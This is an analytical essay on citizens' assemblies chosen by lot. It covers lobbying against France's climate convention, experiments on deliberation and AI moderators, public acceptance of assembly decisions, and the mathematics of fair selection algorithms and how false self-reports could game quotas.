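British Columbia's assembly held public hearings and received about 1,600 written submissions. Its members voted 146 to 7 for a proportional voting system. The parties that benefited from the old system had the most to lose, and the proposal failed in a 2005 referendum because it fell short of the 60 percent threshold that elected politicians had set.

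Private wealth seems to have had little to do with the result. When the province held a second referendum on the proposal in 2009, it gave each side $500,000, and support fell to 39 percent. An assembly's proposal can fail because voters dislike it, or because they never heard the evidence that persuaded the members.

In Ireland, parliament chose the question, and the assembly's members heard from doctors, lawyers, women who had faced the decision, and campaigners on both sides. Almost two-thirds voted to allow abortion for any reason, though they disagreed about the time limit. A parliamentary committee later narrowed this to the first 12 weeks of pregnancy. In 2018, 66.4 percent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban, and parliament passed a law with the 12-week limit.

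Money became an issue mainly around the referendum. Facebook blocked advertisements from foreign groups during the campaign, and Google stopped accepting all referendum advertisements. Ireland's ethics regulator had also ordered Amnesty International's Irish branch to return €137,000 to the Open Society Foundations, founded by the financier George Soros, but a court later quashed the order. The money came from people with moral convictions about abortion rather than from an industry protecting its profits, so the case is weak evidence of how a chemical company would behave.

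In early 2018, after the Irish assembly's abortion sessions had ended, its organisers learned that a recruiter for the polling company had filled seven replacement places through personal contacts. They removed all seven people. The recruiter was apparently just trying to save effort, but someone with a political motive could have used the same method.

German-speaking Belgium has tried to protect the agenda by having a permanent council, rather than the government, choose the topics for separate citizens' assemblies. A third of the council leaves every six months. The regional parliament still decides what to adopt, but its members must discuss the assemblies' recommendations and explain why they reject any. Few large companies would find the council worth capturing, because the region has only about 80,000 people and the assemblies have dealt with subjects such as nursing care, inclusive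 education and housing.

The French convention of 2025 considered how to organise children's days, weeks and holidays. It proposed a five-day week in primary schools and a 9 a.m. start for older pupils. Teachers, local authorities, bus companies and tourism businesses had a stake in the outcome. The convention reported in November to a government without a parliamentary majority, so opponents could easily wait.

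### How industry answered the French climate convention

France's climate convention threatened bigger businesses. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in 2019 after the yellow-vest protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. The CESE, an official advisory council of employers, unions and associations, organised it. According to the CESE's *Après 8 mois de travail, la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), the members delivered their proposals on 21 June 2020 after more than eight months of hearings and debates.

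Macron promised to pass on 146 of the convention's 149 proposals "without filter". One of the three he refused was a 4 percent tax on large companies' dividends. Landemore, who observed the convention as a researcher, told Washington Monthly that its biggest proposal was compulsory insulation of homes and public buildings, with most of the cost falling on those who could afford it. This fits the idea that people drawn by lot are willing to make the rich pay more.

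*Lobbys contre citoyens* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021) documents how businesses responded. They had apparently not taken the convention seriously while it was meeting, and the proposals and Macron's promise shocked them. The car, aviation, farm-chemical and advertising industries then began a large lobbying campaign. They hired lobbying firms, sought support from local politicians and unions worried about jobs, and used the pandemic to argue that new rules would do too much damage.

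There is some direct evidence of lobbying. The campaign group Foodwatch published a leaked letter in which the food industry's association opposed a ban on junk-food advertising. A lobbying firm called Argonium declared contacts with several ministries about the convention but did not name its client. Air France used another firm. The official lobbying register is of limited use because it has many exemptions and firms file months after the event.

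The industries also had allies inside the government. The civil aviation authority estimated that a proposed charge on air tickets would cost €3 billion and 70,000 jobs, and the industry repeated those figures widely. The agriculture ministry wrote a note criticising a proposed fertiliser charge. Verheecke and Petitjean blame the close ties between officials and the companies they regulate for this. For example, the head of the car industry's association was a former minister. The officials may also have believed the charges were harmful, especially in 2020, when most aircraft were on the ground.

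By February 2021 the government had a bill ready. Verheecke and Petitjean list 19 of the convention's leading proposals, and none of them survived intact:

| Fate in the bill | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 5 | A ban on junk-food advertising |
| Reduced to almost nothing | 3 | A ban on selling the most polluting new cars from 2025, which became a target |
| Postponed | 4 | The charge on air tickets |
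| Greatly weakened | 4 | A ban on domestic flights where a train takes under four hours, which became two and a half hours |
| Weakened | 3 | Limits on building over open land, with an exemption for online retailers' warehouses |

Lobbying plausibly explains much of this, but not all. The government also dropped large investments in railways and interest-free loans for cleaner cars, which would have benefited rail and car companies. It may have dropped them because they would have cost the state money. But the charges on air tickets and fertiliser and the end of a tax break on diesel would have raised money, and the government postponed all three after an organised industry opposed each one. The case for industry influence is therefore strongest on taxes, where the government gave up revenue.

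Verheecke and Petitjean wrote for the Observatoire des multinationales, a watchdog critical of large companies, and they chose which proposals to list. The Observatoire acknowledges in the English version of the report that the French government insisted the bill preserved the essence of the convention's work. How much of that work the government adopted depends largely on how one counts. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre judged that the government had taken up 10 percent of the proposals unchanged, altered 37 percent and rejected 53 percent. The convention's members met again that winter and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

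A dispute over the 2021 budget helps explain the gap between these judgements. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that the government described as partly or fully implemented, although they were missing from the budget bill where they belonged. For example, the convention had asked the state to support compostable packaging made from plants. The government pointed to €80 million to help local councils collect food and garden waste, which could help them deal with compostable packaging but doesn't support its production.

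The bill then went through both houses of parliament. Réseau Action Climat's *Tableau comparatif* (2021) compares the original proposals with each version of the bill. The convention had wanted to ban advertising in every medium for the most polluting products. By the time the bill reached parliament, the ban covered only direct advertising for fossil fuels, of which there was hardly any. The restriction on flights became law, but when it took effect in 2023 it stopped only three routes, all from Paris-Orly. Air France had already agreed in 2020 to drop such routes in return for a government rescue.

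After the convention, its members formed an association, Les 150, to defend their proposals, and the special committee on the bill at the Assemblée nationale invited some of them to its first hearing. Two official advisory councils also thought the bill fell short, though one of them, the CESE, had organised the convention and wanted it to succeed. The proposals therefore had more public support than critics of sortition might expect, but trade associations, with permanent staff and regular access to ministries, still had more influence.

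The convention supports the prediction that organised interests will wait to apply pressure until an advisory body has reported. The documented pressure came overwhelmingly at the last of the five points, when ministers and parliament were deciding which recommendations to keep. There is little sign that companies tried to influence the pool, the draw or individual members, though earlier lobbying might have left fewer traces.

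France's experience can't show whether an ordinary climate bill would have done better. The same industries would have lobbied against that bill too, and without the convention the government might never have proposed limits on flights or advertising. But the convention clearly failed to protect its proposals once elected politicians had them, which a body with the power to make law might have done.

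### Who pays for assemblies

Public authorities call most assemblies and civic groups call some, according to Agora's *Closing the Gap Between Citizen Participation and Mainstream Politics*. Public money limits private donors' influence, but it gives the government control over the budget, the question and usually the timing. Macron had an interest in calming the yellow-vest protests, and politicians can use an assembly to delay a difficult decision.

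Private foundations have paid for some prominent assemblies. The House of Commons contributed £120,000 of the £520,000 budget for Climate Assembly UK, and two charitable foundations paid the rest. One of them was the European Climate Foundation, whose chief executive, Laurence Tubiana, also co-chaired the committee that oversaw the French convention. Both foundations wanted strong action on climate change, though they had no products to sell. It is fair to ask a climate foundation the same questions about the choice of experts that a fossil-fuel company would face if it funded an assembly. Private wealth also supports the wider field. Luca Belgiorno-Nettis, a businessman from a wealthy family, started the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that promotes and runs citizens' juries.

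Technology companies have begun to pay for public deliberation about their own products. In 2022 Meta and researchers at Stanford University brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. A second forum in 2023 asked roughly 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. In 2025 Stanford announced a similar forum on AI agents, backed by companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. These were deliberative polls, which measure how people's opinions change after discussion. Participants did not draft laws or company rules.

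In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each, or $1 million in total, to experiment with ways for the public to influence AI systems. The AI industry's super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 midterms.

The companies didn't need to bribe anyone in these forums, because they could choose a subject they were comfortable discussing, help decide what participants learned about it, and ignore any answer they disliked. University researchers can make the discussion fair, and Stanford's involvement probably did, but they can't make a company ask whether it should sell the product at all. A state that wanted independent advice on AI could pay for the assembly, or require companies to contribute to a fund they didn't control.

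### When nobody tries to buy the members

The lack of bribery scandals at modern assemblies offers little reassurance, since none of the national ones described here could make law by itself. If someone tried to bribe members of one in ten lawmaking assemblies, a study of ten that could detect every attempt would still have a 35 percent chance of finding none.

The older cases had much higher stakes, and rich people looked for ways around the lottery. But those cities had no independent prosecutors or free press, and most of their citizens could not take part, so a modern lawmaking assembly might resist wealth better than Florence did. It would face companies with far more money relative to each member's income, though, and professional lobbyists who could look for weaknesses in the rules.

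A trial of sortition lasting a few years could easily miss the kind of combination of conditions that undermined it in Florence. The city had been drawing names for about a century before the Medici took control, and the system had worked fairly well for much of that time. It took a war, an empty treasury and one exceptionally rich lender to change that.

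## Experiments on influence and inequality among people who deliberate

France held only one climate convention, so nobody can know what its members would have proposed after a different briefing or if more of them had been rich. Researchers can answer such questions by running experiments that change one thing at a time. Experiments on deliberation mostly concern the briefing and the members themselves, two of the five points of influence.

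### Whether better-off members win the others over

The largest body of evidence comes from deliberative polls. Organisers invite a random sample of the public, randomly assign them to small, lightly moderated groups, and provide balanced briefing papers and sessions with experts. Participants fill in the same anonymous questionnaire before and after. Researchers who run these polls pooled results from 21 of them, mostly from the United States and Britain, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups.

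The researchers scored every opinion from 0 to 1 and checked whether each group's average moved towards the view its advantaged members held at the start. Suppose a group begins with an average of 0.6, while its richer members average 0.8. A rise in the group's average to 0.65 would score +0.05 for domination, and a fall to 0.55 would score −0.05.

The researchers did this for men, for people with above-median education or income, and for people with all three advantages. In each case, groups moved towards the advantaged between 44.7 and 48.5 percent of the time. The average shift was never larger than 0.015 in either direction, even though the average person's opinion changed by 0.2. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other, and when gender, education and income were considered separately, the advantaged moved slightly further.

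This is good evidence that ordinary differences in income don't decide the outcome of a well-run discussion. It is weaker evidence about great wealth, since the richer half of a random sample is mostly people with decent salaries. The score would also miss the influence of richer members who kept their group from moving away from their views. And the participants only had to fill in a private questionnaire, not reach a decision together.

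Groups that have to agree on something show more inequality. In *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (1957), Fred Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins recorded 49 mock juries of people drawn by lot by courts. Men and people in higher-status occupations talked more and had more influence. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker asked 94 groups of five to choose a rule for distributing income. They varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. In most mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

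Who speaks can affect what the poor receive. In a later paper from this research, *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* (2014), Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Nicholas Goedert found that majority-rule groups with many women talked more about people in need and made more generous decisions. A table of eight filled purely at random would have two or fewer women about 14 percent of the time. Organisers would do better to balance the tables deliberately, which costs nothing and is hard for a lobbyist to undo.

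### Which subjects a briefing can move

People change their minds more easily about subjects they have never considered. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, ran an experiment inside a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed expanding the local airport first and sharing tax revenue between towns second. The other half took them in reverse order, so the researchers could compare people who had discussed a subject with people who hadn't yet. Discussion only slightly changed views about the airport, a familiar local controversy. It had a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, which had received little attention.

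The political scientist Marina Lindell cites similar evidence about people: participants who know less tend to change their opinions more. An industry that could influence a briefing would therefore gain most when the subject is obscure and the members are inexperienced. Guerrero's single-issue legislatures would combine both conditions, at least in a member's first year.

Changing one's mind is often good. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion changes after deliberation to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments. But being open to such arguments protects an assembly only if both sides can afford to prepare them. Everyone in the New Haven poll received balanced materials, so the experiment can't show how far a slanted briefing would have moved them.

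### Leaders chosen by lot

People who win a contest may be more likely to conclude that they deserve special rewards than people who win a lottery and know they were lucky. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested this idea in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* with 864 people in groups of six. Everyone took a general knowledge test. Each group got its leader through a contest based on the test, a lottery, or a contest followed by a lottery. The leader then divided points that the experimenters exchanged for money. An equal split gave everybody 210 points. The greediest option gave the leader 370 and everyone else 10, which reduced the total by two-thirds.

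| How the group got its leader | Selfish choices by overconfident leaders | Selfish choices by other leaders | Selfish choices by all leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Contest, then lottery | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery alone | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues emphasise the result for overconfident leaders, who had overestimated their own test scores. These leaders behaved much less selfishly when a lottery followed the contest, while a lottery alone made no statistically significant difference. The other leaders showed the opposite pattern, which Berger and colleagues leave for future research. Across all leaders, selfishness was almost the same under the three methods.

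This weakly supports the idea that a lottery makes people in power more honest. Most participants were students, and leaders had power over five strangers for only a few minutes. Leaders chosen by lottery had also answered fewer questions correctly, averaging 11.8 out of 30, compared with 12.1 for the mixed method and 15.5 for the contest.

A better argument for lotteries is that people who put themselves forward for a role may do worse in it than people chosen at random. In *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), Ben Weidmann and colleagues describe an experiment that compared managers who had promoted themselves with managers chosen by lottery or for measured skills. They found that the self-promoters did worse than the managers chosen by lottery, partly because they were overconfident, and that choosing people for their decision-making skill worked best. Elections resemble self-promotion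 in that candidates must want the job, though voters can reject bad ones.

Lotteries might also encourage different people to come forward. *Focal random selection closes the gender gap in competitiveness* (Berger, Osterloh and Rost, 2020) found that women became as willing as men to compete when a lottery among shortlisted candidates decided the winner.

### AI mediators and moderators

Assemblies usually rely on human facilitators, and researchers have begun to test whether AI could do some of their work. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people.

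Members of a small group write their opinions. A language model, which is a program trained to produce text, drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system produces a revised one.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The margin was modest, but the AI took seconds rather than the minutes human mediators needed. Groups also disagreed less afterwards, unlike those that discussed the subject without a mediator.

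The voting rule gives the system's designers considerable control. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that designers could weigh all preferences equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person. They also report that the original system gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers justified once members had submitted criticisms. This might protect a vulnerable group or, on a question about land tax, a few large landowners.

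Some critics object to the aim of producing agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Palomo Hernández that the goal set for the AI, its training data and its method of combining opinions all reflect a particular view of what deliberation is for. Whoever makes these choices influences the discussion before it begins.

A newer experiment shows that an AI moderator can affect a decision even when nobody asks it to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money among charities, $7,200 in total. Each discussion lasted five minutes. In the larger of two studies, 675 people tried three arrangements: no moderator, an AI that summarised the discussion, and an AI that questioned weak reasoning and hasty agreement.

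Neither AI moderator significantly increased agreement. But the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning AI than with no moderator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. A charity that would otherwise get a third of the money would lose about a sixth of its share if it lost 5.5 points. Parisi and colleagues think the moderators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. They hadn't planned the study around this effect, and with nine charities and two moderators some differences would arise by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

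The participants preferred having an AI moderator, often because they felt it included everyone. Yet they took speaking turns just as unequally as before. Organisers therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to tell whether a moderator is fair.

AI moderators can be more useful when a question has a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person knew some facts that the others didn't, and no one could identify the best candidate alone. Without help, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly. With an AI that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested alternatives, 26 of 46 did. The AI wasn't given the answer. Some members contributed many more words than others, with or without the AI.

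The AI worked equally well whether it addressed the whole group or sent each member private messages. Private advice would be risky in an assembly with real power, because no other member could challenge it. A company that supplied the assistants could favour its own position in 450 separate conversations.

Public messages are easier to check but could still steer a group, as the charity experiment showed. Organisers could randomly assign moderators from competing suppliers to tables and compare the results. An assembly of 450 would have about 56 tables of eight, enough to reveal a large bias but probably not a small one. Organisers could also publish the moderators' instructions, although Parisi and colleagues' moderators shifted money without being told to.

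### Language models in place of participants

Real experiments on assemblies are slow and expensive. In *A replica for our democracies?*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2025) suggest first testing different designs on a computer model of the public. This would be very useful if simulated citizens changed their minds for the same reasons as real ones, but so far they don't.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) told six language models to play Korean citizens of different ages, sexes, regions and levels of education. The models' answers to survey questions differed from those of real Koreans by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons between two demographic groups, the main model correctly reproduced which group was more favourable to a policy only 49 times.

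Jang and colleagues then tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, support for finishing them went from 57.0 percent at the start to 59.3 percent after the briefing and 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation. Among the simulated participants, support started at 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model. After three rounds of debate, a majority of the simulated participants opposed finishing the reactors under all six models.

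Much of the change in opinion in the simulated debates apparently came from the model and not from the discussion. Simulated participants who never saw each other's arguments reached similar opinions to those who did. The debates still looked convincing, with polite replies and frequent changes of mind.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared five models with the 526 voters who took part in America in One Room, a 2019 event in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 10, the voters' hostility to the other party fell by 0.21 points. It rose by 0.50 in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, fell by more than a point in three other models, and hardly changed in the fifth. Replacing the political briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess made hostility fall by 0.75 points in both models tested this way. The comparison with the voters isn't exact, because they also spent a weekend talking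 to one another, but articles unrelated to politics shouldn't reduce anyone's hostility to the other party.

A more ambitious idea is to let an AI represent a particular person who is too busy to attend. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate for them. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, and users who agree to an interview may be unusual. Still, if a busy cleaner's agent writes an opinion without interviewing them on the topic, the opinion submitted in the cleaner's name may be the model's.

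If a government used simulated citizens to choose an assembly's agenda, the companies that trained the models would gain influence, whether or not they wanted it. Jang and colleagues think it would be safer to use simulated citizens to find arguments that organisers might have missed, which real members could then judge.

### Whether the public accepts unwelcome decisions

An assembly that resisted wealthy interests would still need the public to accept its decisions. Researchers usually study this with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen respondents read different accounts of how a decision was made and say how legitimate it seems. Germann surveyed 1,308 people for *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* and found that involving a minipublic can make a decision process seem considerably more legitimate. Even minor biases in the minipublic's membership could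 weaken this benefit.

People may accept an assembly's decision even when they dislike it. *Perception of the legitimacy of citizens' assemblies in deeply divided places* studied Northern Ireland through a survey, an experiment and interviews with politicians. The public generally supported letting a citizens' assembly decide, even when they disagreed with its decision. People with strong ideological views were less supportive. Elected politicians opposed giving an assembly the power to decide but were more willing to let it make recommendations.

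The outcome still matters a great deal. After Luxembourg's climate assembly of 2022, agreement with its proposals best predicted whether people would accept them. People who disagreed were more accepting if they thought the assembly was legitimate and fair. In an Irish experiment with 2,146 people, researchers randomly assigned participants to the winning or losing side of three referendums. Each extra loss reduced acceptance of the decision, and three losses damaged the perceived legitimacy of the whole political system. A minority that kept losing in a legislature chosen by lottery might react the same way, and it would have no future election to try to win.

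People who take part in a deliberation may find it easier to accept losing than people who don't. *Losers' consent in a deliberative assembly* covers roughly 100 people who deliberated in June 2023. National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* describes how members on the losing side accepted the result. They had heard the other side's reasons and had a chance to answer them, an opportunity most citizens would never have.

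Politicians also risk losing support when they ignore an assembly. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, noted that earlier research had overlooked this risk. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) tested it with 3,102 Belgians in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* Political support was higher when a government adopted a minipublic's recommendations than when politicians decided without one, but lower when the government rejected the recommendations. An industry that persuades ministers to drop a recommendation may therefore leave political support lower than if no assembly had met.

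These respondents read short descriptions and had not seen a campaign portraying the assembly as biased or incompetent. A company that lost a decision would have a strong incentive to run such a campaign. Germann's result suggests that the company might begin by advertising how the assembly differs from the population, as almost every assembly does in some way.

### What nobody has tested

Nobody has tested whether a well-funded campaign can sway a randomly chosen body with real power. In the experiments on deliberation, no company had money to spend on influencing participants, and no participant could expect a job in return for a vote that favored the company. Researchers also haven't followed members through several years in office to see whether lobbyists gradually win them over.

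Even a small effect of lobbying could decide a vote. Suppose that 450 members vote independently and each has a 50 percent chance of siding with an industry. If lobbying raises this to 55 percent, the industry's chance of winning a majority rises from about half to 98 percent. Researchers would need about 3,100 participants, half of whom met the lobbyists, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent. They would need more to account for members' influence on one another.

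If each assembly had 110 members, as Climate Assembly UK did, 3,100 people would require 29 assemblies. Climate Assembly UK cost £520,000, so the experiment would cost about £15 million. Towns could give each assembly control of a real budget, and in half of the assemblies researchers could pay professional lobbyists to argue for one way of spending it. The researchers couldn't ethically offer bribes, and the budgets would need to be small because residents would have to live with the results. These limits would make the test less realistic, but it would still show whether professional lobbying moves people chosen by lot when their decision counts.

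## The mathematics of drawing an assembly and of cheating the draw

A company that can't persuade 110 strangers might try to get some of its own people drawn instead. Whether that is practical depends on how organisers run the draw, and researchers can answer much of the question by calculation, without a £15 million experiment. Most of this research comes from a group of computer scientists that includes Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and Ariel Procaccia. They have analysed the methods organisers used and written some of the software that replaced them.

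### Who ends up in the volunteer pool

In an ideal lottery, organisers would draw k members straight from a population of n people, and everyone drawn would turn up. Each person would have a k/n chance of selection, which is one in 500,000 for 100 seats and 50 million adults. Every group would also get roughly its share of the seats, including groups that no organiser had thought about. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of identity theft victims, who would hold about 17 of the 100 seats if they made up 17 percent of the population.

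Real assemblies can't work this way because so few people accept the invitation. Response rates are typically between 2 and 5 percent (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*). At 3 percent, an organiser who wants 1,000 volunteers has to invite about 33,000 people. British Columbia's response rate of one in thirteen, or about 8 percent, was very good by this standard.

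Graduates and people who already care about the subject are more likely to volunteer. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real assembly. Organisers write to 1,000 households about climate policy and get 100 volunteers. A fifth of the population is not very concerned about climate change, but only 4 of the volunteers are. If one person answers for each household, about 2 percent of the less concerned people accepted, compared with 12 percent of the more concerned. A plain lottery among the volunteers for ten seats would give the less concerned 0.4 seats on average, rather than the two that would match their share of the population.

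Organisers therefore set quotas. A 100-seat assembly might have to include between 16 and 20 people who are not very concerned about climate change. Quotas correct the shares of the groups they cover but may do little for other groups. Separate quotas for women and for young people, for example, don't guarantee a fair number of young women. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) says that quotas "supposedly" compensate for an unrepresentative pool. The scepticism is fair, because a quota can ensure that 30 members have low incomes, but all 30 will still be people with enough time and confidence to volunteer.

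Sending the invitations can be difficult too. In countries such as Germany, addresses are kept in municipal registers, and organisers can deal with only a limited number of municipalities. In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, Gölz, Maly and colleagues develop ways to choose municipalities that still give everyone an equal chance of being invited. The basic idea is that if a city of a million people is ten times as likely to be chosen as a town of 100,000, and each chosen place gets the same number of letters, residents of both have the same chance of receiving one.

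### Giving more weight to people who rarely volunteer

Once the pool of volunteers is fixed, their selection probabilities add up to the number of seats. If 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, their average chance is 10 percent, and no method can raise one person's chance without lowering someone else's. The methods differ in how they divide these chances among the volunteers.

Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, tried to equalise chances of selection across the whole population, including people who never received an invitation. Their method estimates how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation and sets their probability of selection in inverse proportion, so someone from a group that accepts half as often gets twice the chance in the draw.

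In the climate example, the less concerned accept 2 percent of the time and the more concerned 12 percent, so a less concerned volunteer should have six times a more concerned volunteer's chance of a seat. With ten seats to fill, each of the 4 less concerned volunteers should have a 50 percent chance and each of the 96 more concerned volunteers an 8.3 percent chance. Anyone who receives a letter then has a 1 percent chance of accepting and getting a seat, whether less concerned (2 percent times 50 percent) or more concerned (12 percent times 8.3 percent).

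If organisers send enough letters, the method guarantees everyone in the population a chance close to k/n. But it follows quotas more loosely. A group's seats can differ from its share by about one seat for every category with quotas, such as age or region, plus a margin that shrinks as organisers send more letters.

A bigger weakness is that nobody knows how likely each person was to accept the invitation. Organisers have records of the volunteers but not of the people who didn't reply, so Flanigan and colleagues compare the volunteers with a survey of the general public. This only works for characteristics recorded in both datasets. If rich people volunteer twice as often as others of the same age and education, and nobody asked about wealth, the weights will leave the rich overrepresented. The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of accepting, because no weighting can correct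 for the absence of people who never would.

### Filling the scarcest quota first

Practitioners had meanwhile developed their own methods, which concentrated on meeting the quotas. The best documented is LEGACY, which the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used for years. It is a greedy method, meaning that it takes whatever step looks best at the moment:

1. For each group, take the minimum number of seats it still needs and divide by the number of its volunteers left in the pool. A high result means the group is scarce.
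2. Choose one volunteer at random from the scarcest group.
3. If a group has reached its maximum, remove its other volunteers from the pool.
4. Repeat until the seats are full, and start again if the result breaks a quota.

Finding any valid panel can be a very hard computing problem, so it was an achievement that this usually worked. But nobody controlled each person's chance of being selected, and some chances were tiny. Flanigan and colleagues imagine a pool of 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. The assembly has 200 seats and needs at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. Drawing 100 men and 100 women at random would meet every quota and give everyone a 10 percent chance.

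The greedy method starts with the liberals, because there are 999 of them and at least 1,000 people in every other group. After it has picked a liberal, men are the scarcest group, and the two groups alternate for the first 198 seats. The conservative woman is neither a man nor a liberal, so she can only get one of the last two seats, and her chance is at most 0.2 percent.

Real draws had the same problem. In nine of the ten assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues examined, the greedy method gave at least one volunteer a chance of selection close to zero. One of the ten had 1,727 volunteers and 110 seats, the same numbers as Climate Assembly UK. Its unluckiest volunteer had at most a 0.03 percent chance, compared with an average of 6.4 percent.

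The volunteers least likely to be selected tended to have several characteristics that were common in the pool. Such people volunteer more often, but not by enough to make up for their low chance of selection. The average chance was typically more than a hundred times the lowest, and when 2 to 5 percent of people accept, nobody can be a hundred times as likely to accept as the average person.

### Making the chances as equal as possible

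LEXIMIN, the replacement that Flanigan and colleagues published in 2021, raises the lowest selection probability as far as the quotas allow. It then does the same for the second lowest, and so on.

In one of their examples, five volunteers compete for three seats. Exactly one member must be old, two must be young, and both sexes must be present. Bob and Ella are the only old volunteers, so they compete for one seat, and the fairest result is a 50 percent chance each, which LEXIMIN gives them. The greedy method can give Bob a two-thirds chance and Ella one-third.

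LEXIMIN works with whole panels instead of picking people one at a time. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then looks for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats this until no such panel exists. The final lottery is provably the fairest possible by this measure, and the organisers draw one panel from it.

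Under LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be chosen in each of the ten assemblies had between 26 and 65 percent of the average chance. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, the lowest chance rose from at most 0.03 percent to 2.6 percent. In a typical assembly, the greedy method had given 46 percent of volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone, so the change helped more than a few people. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

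LEXIMIN equalises chances of selection only among volunteers. It also does little to limit the highest chances, which leaves it open to cheating.

### When a false answer pays

Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for an assembly of 100 on climate policy. The organisers reserve 5 seats for people who doubt that the climate is changing, but only 10 of the volunteers are doubters. Each doubter has a 50 percent chance of a seat. The other 990 volunteers share 95 seats, so each has about a 9.6 percent chance.

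If one of the 990 pretends to be a doubter, 11 people compete for the 5 seats, and the impostor's chance rises to 45.5 percent. More impostors would reduce the reward:

| False claims | Chance for each claimed doubter | Chance for everyone else | Seats real doubters can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.6% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 45.5% | 9.6% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 25% | 9.7% | 2.5 |
| 40 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |

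Lying stops being worthwhile only when there are 40 impostors, and by then they can expect four of the five seats. An oil company with ten employees in the pool could expect about one seat if the employees answered honestly and 2.5 if they all claimed to be doubters. The company would be taking seats from people who might have agreed with it, so a group that wanted strict climate rules would gain more from the same trick.

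Flanigan and colleagues show that this problem has no complete solution. If some groups volunteer less than others, any method that meets the quotas must give their members higher chances of selection, so other people can gain by claiming to belong to those groups. But some methods are much worse than others. With LEXIMIN, a single liar can sometimes be certain of a seat, however large the pool.

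Their proof uses a case like the following. Half the members must live in cities and half in the country, and half must be worried about the climate and half unworried. Most volunteers are worried city people. The pool also contains worried country people and unworried city people, but no unworried country people. The two smaller groups must then fill every seat, because adding a worried city person would upset one of the balances. If one worried city person claims to be an unworried country person, a panel that includes the impostor also has room for one honest worried city person. LEXIMIN therefore puts the impostor on every panel, to give the large excluded group some chance of selection.

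Cheats don't need to understand the mathematics. Flanigan and colleagues used data from eight real assemblies to test LEXIMIN against strategies for cheating, including a simple one in which a volunteer claims whichever characteristics are most underrepresented in the pool. The possible gain from lying stayed large even when they enlarged the pool by copying it several times. Cheats can guess which characteristics to claim, because organisers publish their quotas or take them from the census, and some gaps in the pool are easy to predict. For example, people who don't care about the climate rarely volunteer to discuss it.

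### Limiting the highest chances

One remedy is to keep the highest selection probability as low as possible. Flanigan and colleagues found that, as the pool grows, this reduces the reward for lying roughly as fast as any method can. However, in each of the eight assemblies it gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection, bringing back the unfairness that LEXIMIN removed.

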